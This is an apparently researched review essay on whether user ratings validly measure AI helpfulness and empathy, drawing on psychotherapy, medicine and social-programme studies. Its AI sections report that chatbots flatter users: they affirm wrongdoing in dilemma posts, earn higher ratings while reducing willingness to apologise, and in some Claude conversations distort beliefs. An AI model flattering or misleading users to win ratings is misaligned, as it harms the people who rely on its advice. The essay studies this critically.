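# How reliable user ratings are as measures of AI helpfulness and empathy

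## User ratings, and what makes a measure reliable

A user rating is a person's judgment of the help they got from an AI system. It may be a thumbs-up under a reply, a score out of seven, a choice between two answers or a questionnaire. Developers collect ratings to compare systems and to train new ones. Researchers collect them to find out whether people feel understood by a machine. A favorable rating from the person who got the help is not obviously evidence that the help was good. Therapists, doctors and teachers faced this problem long before chatbots, because their clients, patients and students rate them too.

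A woman might tell a chatbot about a quarrel with her partner, read that her anger makes sense and that she was right to walk out, and press thumbs-up. She may have felt heard, just liked the tone, or thought the advice correct. Someone who later sees her rating in a dataset may take it to mean that the advice did her good, but she could not have known that when she gave the rating, because she had not yet spoken to her partner.

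People can give higher ratings to a chatbot that leaves them less willing to repair a conflict. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some used a sycophantic version that affirmed whatever they had done, and others used a version that did not. People who used the sycophantic version rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also judged themselves more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The experiment measured intentions rather than actual apologies, and some of these people may not have owed anyone an apology.

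*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in feedback from users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's AI chatbot. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. In a wider sample of 1.5 million conversations, some users sent messages that the AI had drafted for them and then regretted it ("it wasn't me"). A thumbs-up for the draft would have come before the regret. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, so most thumbs-ups don't conceal a problem of this kind.

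### Kinds of rating, kinds of rater

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the easiest rating to collect, but it is also the crudest because it has only two values. Only people who feel like clicking leave one, so a change in the ratings may reflect a change in who clicks, which Sharma and colleagues give as one possible reason for a trend in their own data. A numerical scale also records degree, but people use the numbers differently, so one person's 5 may be another person's 6. Asking people to choose between two responses avoids this problem because they only have to say which one they prefer. However, they may prefer one response even when both are bad.

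A questionnaire with several items can separate judgments that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down combines into one rating. The woman with the quarrel could report that she felt understood but that the advice was poor. A questionnaire takes more of her time, and it works only if she considers each question separately. A good overall impression tends to raise all the answers, which psychologists call the halo effect.

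Reliability also depends on how much of the conversation a rating covers. In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected 695 conversations between 109 office workers and AI models, and had the workers rate the empathy of each reply and of the whole conversation. Conversations with even one poor reply had substantially lower overall ratings, so an overall rating may not reflect how empathetic users found the typical reply.

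Ratings also differ in who gives them. The recipient is the person who got the help. An observer rates the exchange without having taken part in it, usually from a transcript. An expert rater is an observer with professional training in the kind of help being rated, such as a doctor reading medical advice, who can spot a wrong dose that the patient and a lay observer would both miss.

Observers are convenient because any number of them can read the same transcript, but they don't know the recipient's mood, history or expectations. When the workers in the SENSE-7 study explained their ratings, they cited expectations that did not appear in the conversation. The researchers also had a language model read the conversations and guess the users' ratings on a five-level scale. It was right about 49% of the time, and its ranking of the conversations correlated only modestly with the users' own (0.37,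 where 1 is perfect agreement).

In a second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 804 people read somebody else's dilemma and answered as if it were theirs. Flattery shifted how right they felt by about two points, twice as much as in the live conversations. Part of the gap may come from the dilemmas, which the researchers picked because human readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. Whatever the cause, the size of an effect on readers who imagine themselves in a situation is a poor estimate of its size on participants.

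### Helpfulness and empathy

Helpfulness here means how far the help serves the person's interests, including those they would recognise only on reflection. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, similarly rejects "pleasing the user" as an account of helpfulness and requires "care for their deep interests and intentions". That is the developer's aim, but a rating given on the spot measures only perceived helpfulness. To learn whether the help served the person's interests, someone has to look at an outcome, meaning a change in the person's life or condition that is measured separately from the rating of the help. For the quarrel, an outcome might be whether the couple are on speaking terms a month later.

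Empathy is messier. "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," the psychologist Mark Davis says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. Davis and his co-authors want researchers to stop using the one word for several processes, and they separate three of them:

- Perspective taking is forming a picture of what another person thinks or feels. A friend who can explain why the remark about her mother hurt is doing this.
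- Vicarious affect is having a similar feeling oneself, as when the friend gets upset on hearing the story.
- Sympathy, or compassion, is concern for the other person and a wish to relieve the distress. The friend rings the next day to ask how things are.

Perceived empathy is how far the rater feels that the helper understood and cared, and a helper can score high on it while doing little of what the list describes. An AI system can therefore get high ratings for empathy even though, as the Association's article puts it, it cannot feel another person's pain. Suh and colleagues built their scale around this distinction. Its seven dimensions cover only behaviour that a user can observe, such as whether the replies showed a grasp of the user's feelings, suited the situation and took account of what the user had said earlier.

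Psychotherapy researchers mostly use "empathy" to mean understanding. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, define it as "understanding what another person is experiencing or trying to express". Such understanding can be right or wrong, so researchers can test it. They ask the helper to guess what the client was thinking or feeling, then compare the guess with the client's own answer. How closely the two match is called empathic accuracy. A warm helper who guesses badly will score well on perceived empathy but poorly on empathic accuracy.

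### Where the recipient has the last word

If the woman says she felt heard, nobody is in a position to overrule her. An observer may find the reply canned. An expert may know that the chatbot would have affirmed almost anyone. She felt heard all the same, because feeling heard is a state of hers. (Her report can be careless, or merely polite. That is a reason to ask her more carefully, and no reason to ask someone else.)

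Whether the advice was true is a separate question, which depends on what her partner said and meant. She has only her side of that, and the chatbot has even less, because it has only what she typed. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had voted against the writer in every post, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them. A Reddit vote doesn't establish the truth either, but a writer who felt relieved by the chatbot's verdict would have had no way to tell whether it was sound or automatic. The flattering chatbot in the experiments made this harder because its replies mentioned the other person less often, which gave the user less to check the advice against.

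It is harder still for her to judge whether the advice did her good, because the effects come later and she would have to know how things would have gone with different advice, or with none. One person can't observe that about her own life, though a trial that gives different advice to different groups can estimate the average effect. Some effects may also build up too slowly to show in the rating of any one reply. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) raises the possibility, for example, that if a machine always makes people feel understood, they may come to see friends and partners who have to work at understanding them as second-rate.

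She still has some authority in judging the outcome, because whether she is better off depends partly on what she wants. A separation might be the best thing that happened to her that year. So it makes sense to ask her again later, when she knows how things turned out.

### Consistent and still wrong

Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it or when the rater changes. Validity is how well it captures what people take it to measure. A measure can easily be very reliable but have very little validity.

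In a hypothetical example, 200 users read two replies about the same quarrel, one flattering and one frank, and score each out of seven. The flattering reply averages 6.1 and the frank one 5.5. A week later the users score both again, and nearly everybody gives the same marks. These ratings are very reliable, and they may also be a valid measure of what people like to read. But if the frank reply leads to more reconciliations, anyone who used the scores to pick the reply that does more good would pick the wrong one. Repeating the ratings would lead to the same choice, and collecting ten thousand more would only increase confidence in it.

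A score can be valid for one purpose but not for another. Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of random errors, such as those caused by a bad mood or an accidental tap, because they tend to cancel out in an average. It doesn't reduce a bias that all the raters share.

When the raters are the recipients of the replies, low agreement between them can mean either that the measure is poor or that people differ. Two users who disagree about whether a reply felt warm may both be right, whereas if two observers disagree about whether it contains a factual error, one of them is mistaken. Suh and colleagues found that judgments of empathy are highly individual.

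### Reading a correlation

To find out whether a rating is related to an outcome, researchers usually compute a correlation, written *r*. *Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) sets out the calculation. Researchers express each score as its distance above or below the average, in standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread of the scores). They then multiply each person's two distances and average the products over everybody. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is positive when people who are above average on one score tend to be above average on the other, and near zero when the two have no straight-line relation.

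In psychotherapy, Elliott and colleagues estimated the correlation between a therapist's empathy and the client's outcome at .28, across 82 groups totaling 6,138 clients. People often judge the size of a correlation by squaring it, which makes this one sound negligible. The square of .28 is about .08, so empathy "accounts for" about 8% of the variation in outcomes. This means that predicting each client's outcome from the empathy score, instead of guessing the average for everyone, would cut the average squared error by about 8%.

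Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, think that squaring correlations is misleading, and they illustrate this with a borrowed coin game. A player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps whichever coins land heads. The nickel's correlation with the total payoff is .45 and the dime's is .89, which correctly reflects that the dime is worth twice as much. Squaring the correlations gives 20% and 80%, which makes the dime seem to matter four times as much.

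*A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (Rosenthal and Rubin, 1982) presents a correlation, *r*, in a form that is easier to understand, as a difference in improvement rates. If half of all clients improve, and half have a therapist rated high for empathy and half a therapist rated low, then the share who improve is .50 + *r*/2 in the higher-rated half and .50 − *r*/2 in the lower. For *r* = .28, that gives 64% and 36%, a difference large enough to matter to clients.

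The formula somewhat overstates the relationship. It is exact when both measures have only two values, high or low and improved or not. But empathy and symptom scores mostly run along a scale, and cutting a scale in the middle loses information. For scores like these, Funder and Ozer give a different rule of thumb, a third of *r* instead of half, and the method of Liu and colleagues leads to the same figures.

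| *r* = .28, and half of all clients improve | Both measures have only two values | Both run along a scale, cut at the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, of 100 higher-rated | 64 | 59 |
| Improve, of 100 lower-rated | 36 | 41 |

For ratings on a scale, 59% against 41% represents the correlation more fairly. Neither column counts real clients. In *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD)*, Randolph and Edmondson (2005) report a complaint that lay readers may mistake these standardised percentages for raw data, and they stress that the even split is artificial. If 80% of clients improved, the same two-valued correlation would mean about 91% against 69%.

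Funder and Ozer list correlations of .14 between taking a drug like ibuprofen and getting relief from pain, .26 between being a man and weighing more, and .44 between height and weight in American adults. The correlation of .28 between empathy and outcome is therefore about as strong as the one between sex and weight. A correlation of that size is noticeable across a large group but is a poor basis for predicting one person's outcome. About 40 of every 100 clients in the higher-rated half still fail to improve.

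A correlation also doesn't show which way the influence runs. An empathic therapist may help clients improve, but clients who are already improving may also think more kindly of their therapist. And the .28 correlation comes from people treated by human therapists, so researchers would need to measure separately whether a similar one holds for chatbots.

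## Choosing the rater: clients, therapists and observers in psychotherapy

The correlation of .28 between a therapist's empathy and the client's outcome comes from studies that asked different people about the therapist. Some asked clients whether they felt understood, some had observers listen to tapes of the sessions, and some asked therapists how empathic they thought they had been. Clients' ratings predict outcomes only slightly better than the others, so they aren't a clear choice. Some of that advantage may arise because clients often report on their own progress as well.

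### Four ways to measure empathy

*Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011), the predecessor of the 2018 meta-analysis, divides the measures into four kinds. Client ratings mostly come from the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire based on the work of the psychologist Carl Rogers. He proposed in 1957 that it is the client's perception of empathy that predicts success in therapy, so the client was the natural person to ask.

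Observer ratings typically come from trained listeners who hear two to five minutes of a session. On the oldest scales, they judge whether the therapist's reply takes something away from what the client said, matches it or carries it further. Therapists sometimes rate their own empathy on a version of the Barrett-Lennard questionnaire. To measure empathic accuracy, researchers usually have the therapist fill in a personality scale or a list of symptoms as the client would, and compare the answers with the client's own.

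The book chapter *Empathy*, a longer version of the same analysis, has a separate correlation with outcome for each kind of measure. The ranges in the last column are a rough calculation from the chapter's figures. The calculation treats every sample as having the average of 61 clients and allows for how much the studies disagreed.

| Measure of empathy | Samples | Correlation with outcome | Approximate 95% range |
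|---|---|---|---|
| Client's rating | 38 | .32 | .25 to .39 |
| Observer's rating | 27 | .25 | .16 to .34 |
| Therapist's own rating | 11 | .20 | .09 to .31 |
| Empathic accuracy | 5 | .08 | −.06 to .22 |

Neither the .07 gap between clients and observers nor the gap between clients and therapists was statistically significant. By the same rough calculation, the true difference between clients and observers could be anything from a slight lead for observers to a lead of about .2 for clients. Even a true gap of .07 would matter little in practice. Under the previous section's method for continuous scores, about 60 of every 100 clients in the higher-rated half would improve if clients did the rating, and about 58 if observers did.

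The 2011 figures show only one significant difference, between client ratings and empathic accuracy, and just five samples measured accuracy. Later writers have sometimes overstated the lead of client ratings. The hospital study *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success*, for example, cites two meta-analyses for the claim that patients' ratings predict success significantly better than those of therapists or observers.

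In the 2018 edition, Elliott and colleagues found that ratings by clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcome better than empathic accuracy did. According to Mad in America, a web magazine on mental health care, clients' ratings again did best. The 2018 analysis updates the earlier one and presumably reuses many of its studies, so it provides less confirmation than an independent analysis would.

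The overall estimate fell slightly between the two editions, from .31 to .28. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, widened from .28–.34 to .23–.33, even though the number of clients rose from 3,599 to 6,138, which would normally narrow it. The statistical model is probably the reason. In 2011 the researchers treated every study as an estimate of the same correlation, which makes the interval too narrow when the studies differ, and these differed a lot. About 69% of the variation among the results for client ratings was more than chance would produce, as was 72% for observer ratings. The .32 for client ratings is therefore an average across settings where they predicted outcomes much better or much worse than that.

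Observers often heard only a few minutes of tape, while clients could draw on the whole therapy. But the amount of therapy a rating covered made almost no difference to how well it predicted outcome (the correlation between the two was −.06, or −.02 with larger studies weighted more heavily). A few minutes may be enough to recognise how a therapist usually responds.

Client ratings' advantage over observer ratings in predicting outcomes is too small and uncertain to justify ignoring observers. Mad in America reports that the 2018 authors nevertheless advise therapists to assess clients' views regularly and give them priority. That advice is still sensible, because only clients can say whether they felt understood.

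### How far the raters agree

Clients, observers and therapists usually rate a given therapist's empathy differently, which suggests that they aren't all judging the same quality. In their 2011 review, Elliott and colleagues describe the correlations between different measures of empathy as generally weak. Observers' ratings from tapes correlated only moderately with clients' ratings, and early reviewers found that therapists' ratings of themselves correlated with neither.

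Therapists may be rating their intentions. In *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction*, pairs of people acted out a therapy session in which the therapist concentrated either on the client's emotions or on solutions to the problem. Therapists gave themselves higher scores for empathy when they concentrated on emotions, at 58.4 against 56.3 on one questionnaire. The clients' average scores on it were nearly identical, at 58.4 and 58.2. The therapists had presumably tried harder to be empathic, but their clients felt about equally well understood in both kinds of session. This was role play, so it can't show which of them was the better guide to lasting benefit. (Therapists are also poor at foreseeing which of their clients will get worse.)

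Clients have a different weakness in that they don't clearly separate empathy from other things they like about a therapist. Rogers thought that a therapist also needs positive regard (warm acceptance of the client) and congruence (genuineness). In a 1977 review of more than 20 studies, cited in the 2011 article, ratings of empathy correlated .62 with ratings of congruence and .53 with ratings of positive regard. The book chapter adds a study in which a single underlying score could account for most of the variation in all three. This looks like the halo effect, where a client who rates her therapist as highly empathic may mostly be reporting that she likes him.

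However, when researchers analysed individual questions instead of scale totals, empathy sometimes emerged as a separate factor. Clients may be able to distinguish empathy from other qualities if the questions are specific enough. Good therapists may well be all of warm, genuine and understanding, in which case their ratings on these qualities should correlate.

### The working alliance

Researchers often ask about the whole relationship instead of empathy alone. The working alliance, which is the bond between client and therapist together with their agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy, predicts outcome about as well as empathy does. The 2011 article cites correlations of .22 from a 2000 meta-analysis and .275 from a 2011 one. Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 studies in 2018 and found a correlation close to .275.

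*A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health and addiction treatment* found that therapists' ratings of the alliance were little use for predicting their clients' ratings. Therapists who generally reported strong alliances were no more likely than other therapists to have clients who generally did so (the correlation was −.01). The study also tested whether therapists reported an unusually strong alliance with the same clients who reported one with them, compared with the therapist's other clients. That correlation was .14 and not statistically significant.

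So the claim that the alliance predicts outcome is incomplete unless it specifies who rated the alliance and who rated the outcome. Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) took both into account in *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, an analysis of 152 studies and 827 correlations. They were mainly interested in what therapists contribute to the alliance, and wanted to be sure that any pattern they found did not simply reflect who had given the ratings.

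### When one person rates both the help and the result

Suppose a client completes two questionnaires on the same afternoon, one about the therapist and one about her symptoms. She is in a good mood, or she is someone who tends to answer generously, or she wants to believe that the months in therapy were worth it. Any of these would improve both sets of answers. Across many clients, the two scores would then correlate more strongly than the therapist's actual empathy and the actual change in symptoms do. This is shared-source inflation, and it can arise whenever the same person supplies both measurements. (Surveys of patient satisfaction and student evaluations of teaching can suffer from it too.)

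A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let *s* be the share of the variation in each score that comes from the client's general positivity. Let ρ be the correlation between the parts of the two scores that really are about the therapist and the symptoms, and assume that positivity is unrelated to either. The correlation that researchers see is then

*r* = *s* + (1 − *s*)ρ.

If the true correlation (ρ) is .15 and the client's positivity accounts for 15% of the variation in both scores, the observed correlation is .28, and nearly half of that is an artefact of positivity. If someone else measured the outcome, the client's positivity would no longer connect the two scores, and the correlation would fall to about .14.

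The model could also explain why clients' empathy ratings correlate slightly more strongly with outcome than observers' do (.32 versus .25), even if clients are no better at judging empathy. If .25 is the true correlation, positivity needs to make up only 9% of each of the client's scores to raise it to .32. Random error in observers' ratings lowers their correlation with outcome, so the true correlation may be higher than .25. In that case, even less of the client's .32 would need to come from positivity.

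Shared-source inflation cannot easily explain the whole relation between empathy and outcome, because observers' ratings of empathy predict outcome too. A client's generous mood on the day she reported her symptoms could not have affected the observers' scores. Similarly, earlier work on a dataset used by Zilcha-Mano and colleagues (2018) had shown that patients' ratings of the alliance predicted therapists' ratings of the outcome. Using two raters keeps the patient's response style out of the outcome ratings, but the measurements are still not completely independent, since a therapist who gets on well with a patient may be inclined to see progress.

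Some outcome measures make the problem worse because they are nearly ratings of the therapist. The 2011 analysis counted client satisfaction as an outcome, though it notes that satisfaction overlaps with feeling understood. Satisfaction made up only 6% of the results, so it can't have affected the average much. The article suggests that empathy was slightly better at predicting broad outcomes like satisfaction, but the table in the book chapter gives this little support, with a correlation of .17 that was not significant and one of .00 after weighting.

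The difference is much larger in *A meta-analysis of multicultural competencies and psychotherapy process and outcome* (2015), which covers 20 samples of clients who rated how well their therapist worked with people of different cultural backgrounds. These ratings correlated .29 with improvement, almost the same as the figure for empathy. They correlated .75 with other measures of the therapy itself, such as the working alliance, client satisfaction and the therapist's general competence.

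The correlation of .75 between the questionnaires is poor evidence that the client got better. Clients usually fill them in, and a client who thinks well of her therapist is likely to say so on every form. This general positivity probably isn't the full explanation, because if the true correlation were .30, positivity would have to make up about 64% of every score to raise it to .75. It is more likely that the questionnaires also contain questions about much the same thing in different words.

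The correlations in that analysis averaged .67 in published studies and .28 in unpublished dissertations, which suggests that journals favored strong results. The authors wanted future researchers to develop observer ratings of the same skill and to follow clients over time.

An AI developer who ends a survey with "Did you feel understood?" and "Did this help you?" has the same difficulty, because the two answers will almost certainly correlate even if the conversation changed nothing in the user's life.

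### When improvement comes first

A client who starts sleeping properly again during therapy may rate her therapist more highly because of the improvement. If researchers measure symptoms and collect ratings only at the end of therapy, they will find a positive correlation whether empathy led to the improvement or the improvement led to higher ratings. The 2011 analysis is open to this objection because the empathy measure typically covered the therapy to date, so the rater often knew something about how it was going.

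Observers can make the same mistake. *Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Empathy Using the Vocals of Mental Health Helpline Counselors* compares three ratings of counselors' empathy with callers' distress. None was related to distress at the start of the call. Two had correlations of −.41 and −.44 with distress at the end, so callers tended to finish calmer when the counselor got a high rating. The third correlation was −.23 and not significant. Empathic counselors may have calmed callers down, or counselors may sound more empathic when the caller is calming down anyway.

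The client may also affect how empathic the therapist can be. Researchers in the 1960s found more empathy in sessions with clients who had less severe problems. Clients who can put their feelings into words are also easier to understand. Both kinds of client may do better with any therapist. Empathy may be "at least as much a client variable as it is a therapist variable", according to the 2018 paper, as quoted in Mad in America.

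Researchers can make progress by collecting ratings and symptoms at every session. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues separate a patient's stable tendency to form good or bad alliances from changes in the alliance during treatment. Suppose one patient usually rates the alliance 6 out of 7, another usually rates it 4, and today both give it a 5. The alliance has got worse for the first patient and improved for the second. Researchers therefore subtract each patient's average from her score for each session. They can then test whether her symptoms tend to improve after sessions she rated above her average, allowing for how she was already doing.

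This removes the effect of anything about the patient that stays the same, such as a cheerful temperament or a mild condition, and puts the rating before the result. Outside events can still affect both, since a patient who gets a new job might feel warmer towards her therapist this week and have fewer symptoms next week. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues added a safeguard by using different raters, and asked under what circumstances a therapist's rating of the alliance could predict how the patient would judge the following session.

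Following clients from session to session may also show that empathic accuracy matters more than its correlation of .08 in the table suggests. In *Therapists' Empathic Accuracy Toward Their Clients' Emotions* (2019), when therapists misjudged their clients' positive emotions, the clients reported more symptoms at the next session. The older studies had mostly tested whether the therapist could fill in a questionnaire about the client's personality or symptoms. A therapist could do this well and still miss that the client was upset that day. So the low correlation may be due more to how researchers used to measure accuracy than to accuracy being unimportant. However, an association between one session and the next doesn't prove that the misjudgment caused the symptoms.

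An experiment would be more convincing, but as Elliott and colleagues pointed out in 2011, it would be unethical to assign clients at random to therapists known to lack empathy. A partial solution is to measure therapists' skill outside the therapy, so that a client's progress can't raise her therapist's score. In the randomised trial *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status*, clients had better outcomes and better alliances with therapists who had scored high for interpersonal skill than with low scorers. But skill itself was not assigned at random, so the high scorers may have been better therapists in other ways.

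Researchers have more freedom with chatbots than with therapists, because they can vary a chatbot's replies and leave everything else unchanged. Cheng and colleagues varied flattery and found that it raised ratings but made people less willing to repair a conflict. The positive correlation between ratings and outcomes in psychotherapy therefore may not hold for chatbots.

### Comparing therapists and comparing clients

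Most studies of empathy and outcome compare clients with one another. Someone choosing a therapist or an AI system needs a comparison between helpers, which a correlation across clients doesn't provide.

Suppose therapist A gets an average rating of 6 out of 7 from her clients and therapist B gets an average of 5, but 50% of A's clients improve and 60% of B's do. Among A's clients, those who gave her a 7 may still improve more often than those who gave her a 5, and the same may be true of B's. A researcher who compared clients of the same therapist would correctly report that higher ratings go with better outcomes, but a patient who chose between the two therapists by average rating would pick the less effective one.

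The youth study found a similar pattern. Therapists whose clients generally reported strong alliances were no more likely than other therapists to have clients with good outcomes. But clients who reported a stronger alliance than the same therapist's other clients were more likely to have good outcomes. This might mean that the match between client and therapist matters. It might equally mean that some clients rate any therapist highly and also tend to do well. The researchers could not separate these possibilities in their model.

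Del Re and colleagues came to a more favorable conclusion about therapists from less direct evidence, the number of clients per therapist in each study. If 100 clients share two therapists, almost all the differences in alliance are between clients, but if they have 100 therapists, differences between therapists contribute as well. So if the therapist's contribution matters, the link between alliance and outcome should vary with this ratio. It did, even after the researchers allowed for who rated the alliance and the outcome, the questionnaire used and several other differences between the studies.

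This body of evidence is much larger than one study of young people, and it makes it unlikely that therapists contribute nothing. But the ratio is only indirect evidence of their contribution, because studies with few clients per therapist could differ from the others in unrecorded ways. Del Re and colleagues also describe earlier findings as mixed. The evidence that clients' ratings help predict their own outcomes is therefore stronger than the evidence that therapists' average ratings identify the better therapists.

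Ranking AI systems by their average ratings depends on the second kind of evidence. Even if each of a million users gives a rating that partly reflects how their own conversation went, the system with the higher average may still help people less.

### What trained observers can and can't score

Experts' ratings of a therapist's competence have an average correlation with outcome close to zero, even though experts know what good therapy looks like and so seem the obvious alternative to clients as raters. Webb, DeRubeis and Barber found this in 2010 when they pooled studies in which trained judges listened to recordings and scored competence, meaning how skilfully the therapist carried out the treatment.

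Therapists still need to be competent, but clinical trials tend to use therapists who have been selected and trained to a common standard, and no rating can predict much from very small differences. The 2011 review describes the opposite case, a 1973 study in which most of the therapists scored below the minimum that researchers considered effective. That study also found no significant correlations between empathy and outcome. The review found that empathy was a weaker predictor among more experienced therapists, possibly because they vary less, or because clients forgive an occasional misunderstanding from a therapist who is good at solving problems. An expert may be able to tell a dangerous therapist from a safe one without being able to predict which of two competent therapists will have more success.

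Observers could instead count a specific behavior, such as the commonly used empathic reflection, in which the therapist puts into words what the client has expressed. If a client says that she keeps forgetting what she sat down to do, the therapist might reply that it sounds hard to concentrate. Training programs teach reflection as a basic skill, and trained coders can identify reflections reliably within a given coding system.

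Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, combined 43 samples totalling 2,710 clients and found virtually no relation between empathic reflections and what the client did next in the session, the client's state after the session or the outcome of the treatment. Of the 14 studies in an earlier review, eight found no association with outcome, five found a negative association and only one found a positive one.

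Their method may have lowered the estimate a little, because they entered a correlation of zero whenever a study reported only that a result was not significant, and the true figure may have been somewhat higher. But the 2011 analysis of empathy followed the same convention and still found a correlation of about .3, so this is unlikely to explain the difference. A large share of the studies also concerned substance misuse treated with motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that encourages clients to voice their own reasons for change, and the result may not carry over fully to other therapies.

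The more plausible explanation is that the coders recorded whether a reflection occurred, not whether it was any good. The paper includes a session in which the therapist wrongly guesses that the client is criticising herself, then misses the signs that she is about to disagree. This causes a small rupture between them, but a coder would still count the remark as an empathic reflection. In a more successful exchange, the therapist offers an understanding, the client corrects it, and the therapist adjusts. The researchers found no quantitative studies that compared skilful reflections with clumsy ones.

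A count of reflections can thus also be reliable without being valid. People evaluating chatbots could easily make the same mistake by having a program count phrases like "that sounds really hard". A chatbot can produce such a phrase in every reply, even to users who have just said that it misunderstood them.

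## How satisfaction relates to benefit in medicine, teaching and social programmes

Psychotherapy researchers can seldom randomly assign who receives good help, so most of their evidence is correlational. Researchers in some other fields have run randomised trials, in which they gave help to one group, withheld it from a similar group, and later compared recipients' opinions of the help with the outcomes of both groups. Recipients often liked help that did them no measurable good.

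### Help that people remember fondly

In 1935 Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician, founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study to prevent crime among boys from working-class districts of two Massachusetts cities. His staff sorted 650 boys into 325 pairs matched by age, family background and apparent risk of delinquency, and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would join the program. For about five years, a counselor visited each boy in the program roughly twice a month. Over half of these boys received tutoring, more than 100 received medical or psychiatric attention and a quarter went to summer camp. The boys in the control group only supplied information about themselves. Wartime shortages reduced the study to 253 pairs in 1942.

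McCord traced the men in middle age for *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978). About two thirds of the treated men felt the project had improved their lives, according to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995), and most had fond memories of their counselors. But McCord found that the treated group had done worse than the control group on measures of crime, death, disease, occupational status and job satisfaction. Treated men were more likely to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness and to have died before 35. Among men with at least one conviction, the treated men were more likely to have a second.

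Researchers still disagree about how much harm the program did. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, a history of the study by the team that now runs it, list several weaknesses:

- The coin toss didn't decide every case. Staff matched eight boys after the program had begun, and 40 boys simply joined whichever group a brother was already in.
- The two groups differed only slightly at the start, but the control group had the advantage on 19 of 20 variables.
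- When the team followed the men to about the age of 90, they no longer found any significant difference in mortality.

The result about second convictions also has a problem because it leaves out everyone with a clean record. The coin toss made the two whole groups comparable, but not necessarily the offenders within them. McCord later blamed the summer camps, where boys may have picked up bad habits from each other. But counselors chose who went to camp, so the boys who went may have been more troubled to begin with.

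The men's favorable opinions are a poor guide to the program's benefit even if it harmed nobody, because none of the follow-ups found a significant benefit. By 1956, courts had convicted 107 treated men and 95 controls of a serious crime. Any of the 146 treated men without such a conviction could have credited his counselor, but 158 men in the control group had also avoided one, without a counselor. The treated men had no way of knowing this. They were probably right that somebody had been kind to them and that their lives had turned out all right, but they couldn't tell whether the counseling was the reason.

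Psychological debriefing has a similar history. In a single session soon after a trauma, a counselor takes the person through what happened and how it felt, in the hope of preventing lasting distress. In *A randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing*, Hobbs, Mayou and colleagues (1996) tested this on 106 people admitted to an Oxford hospital after road accidents. One group had a session of about an hour and the other had none. Four months later, debriefing had made no difference. *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* (2003), a reprint of the three-year follow-up, reports that the debriefed patients had significantly more psychiatric symptoms and were more anxious about travel than the untreated group.

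In a larger trial by Small, Lumley and colleagues, published in 2000, midwives in Melbourne offered a debriefing to women who had just had a caesarean or another operative birth. Nearly all the women who had the debriefing rated it as helpful, but six months later they were no less likely to be depressed than women who had received only the usual care.

The evidence that debriefing harms people is weaker than the evidence that it does not help them. The Oxford researchers had three-year data for only 61 of their 106 patients, as NEJM Clinician notes, and data from the 45 who dropped out might have changed the result. Defenders of debriefing also objected that its inventors had meant it for groups of emergency workers, as part of a wider support program, not for injured patients on a ward.

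A treatment that doesn't work, or even does harm, could still get excellent ratings if most people would have recovered without it. In a newspaper report by Hall (2000), *Counselling may harm crash victims*, the researcher Jo Ricks says 75% of victims recover from post-traumatic stress disorder without debriefing. If that is right, and if debriefing were to prevent five recoveries in every 100 people, 70 of every 100 people debriefed would still recover, and most of them might sincerely say that talking it through had helped.

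### Why satisfied patients seem to die sooner, or get safer care

Medical findings about satisfaction appear to conflict. In one large American study, the most satisfied patients were more likely to die, but in a review of 55 studies, better patient experience was mostly associated with safer and more effective care.

The American study, *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), covers 51,946 adults in a national survey who had seen a doctor in the past year. They reported how often their doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them, and rated all their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged the five answers, divided the patients into four groups by satisfaction, and looked at what happened to them from the next year onwards. The table compares the most satisfied group with the least satisfied,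 after adjustment for age, income, insurance, health, previous use of care and other differences.

| Outcome | Most satisfied compared with least satisfied | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency department visit | 8% lower | 16% lower to no difference |
| Odds of a hospital admission | 12% higher | 2% to 23% higher |
| Total health spending | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% higher |
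| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% higher |
| Risk of death at any given time | 26% higher | 5% to 53% higher |

The figure for deaths comes from 36,428 of these patients, of whom 1,396 died over an average of 3.9 years.

Fenton and colleagues suspect that unnecessary care is part of the reason. Patients often ask for a scan or a prescription that would do them little good. Doctors often agree, and the patients are more satisfied. But a scan can turn up a harmless abnormality that leads to an operation, and every drug has side effects. Earlier research had found that doctors whose pay depends more on patient satisfaction are more likely to order advanced imaging for acute low back pain. (Doctors can also refuse a request and keep the patient satisfied if they address the worry behind it, but that takes longer.)

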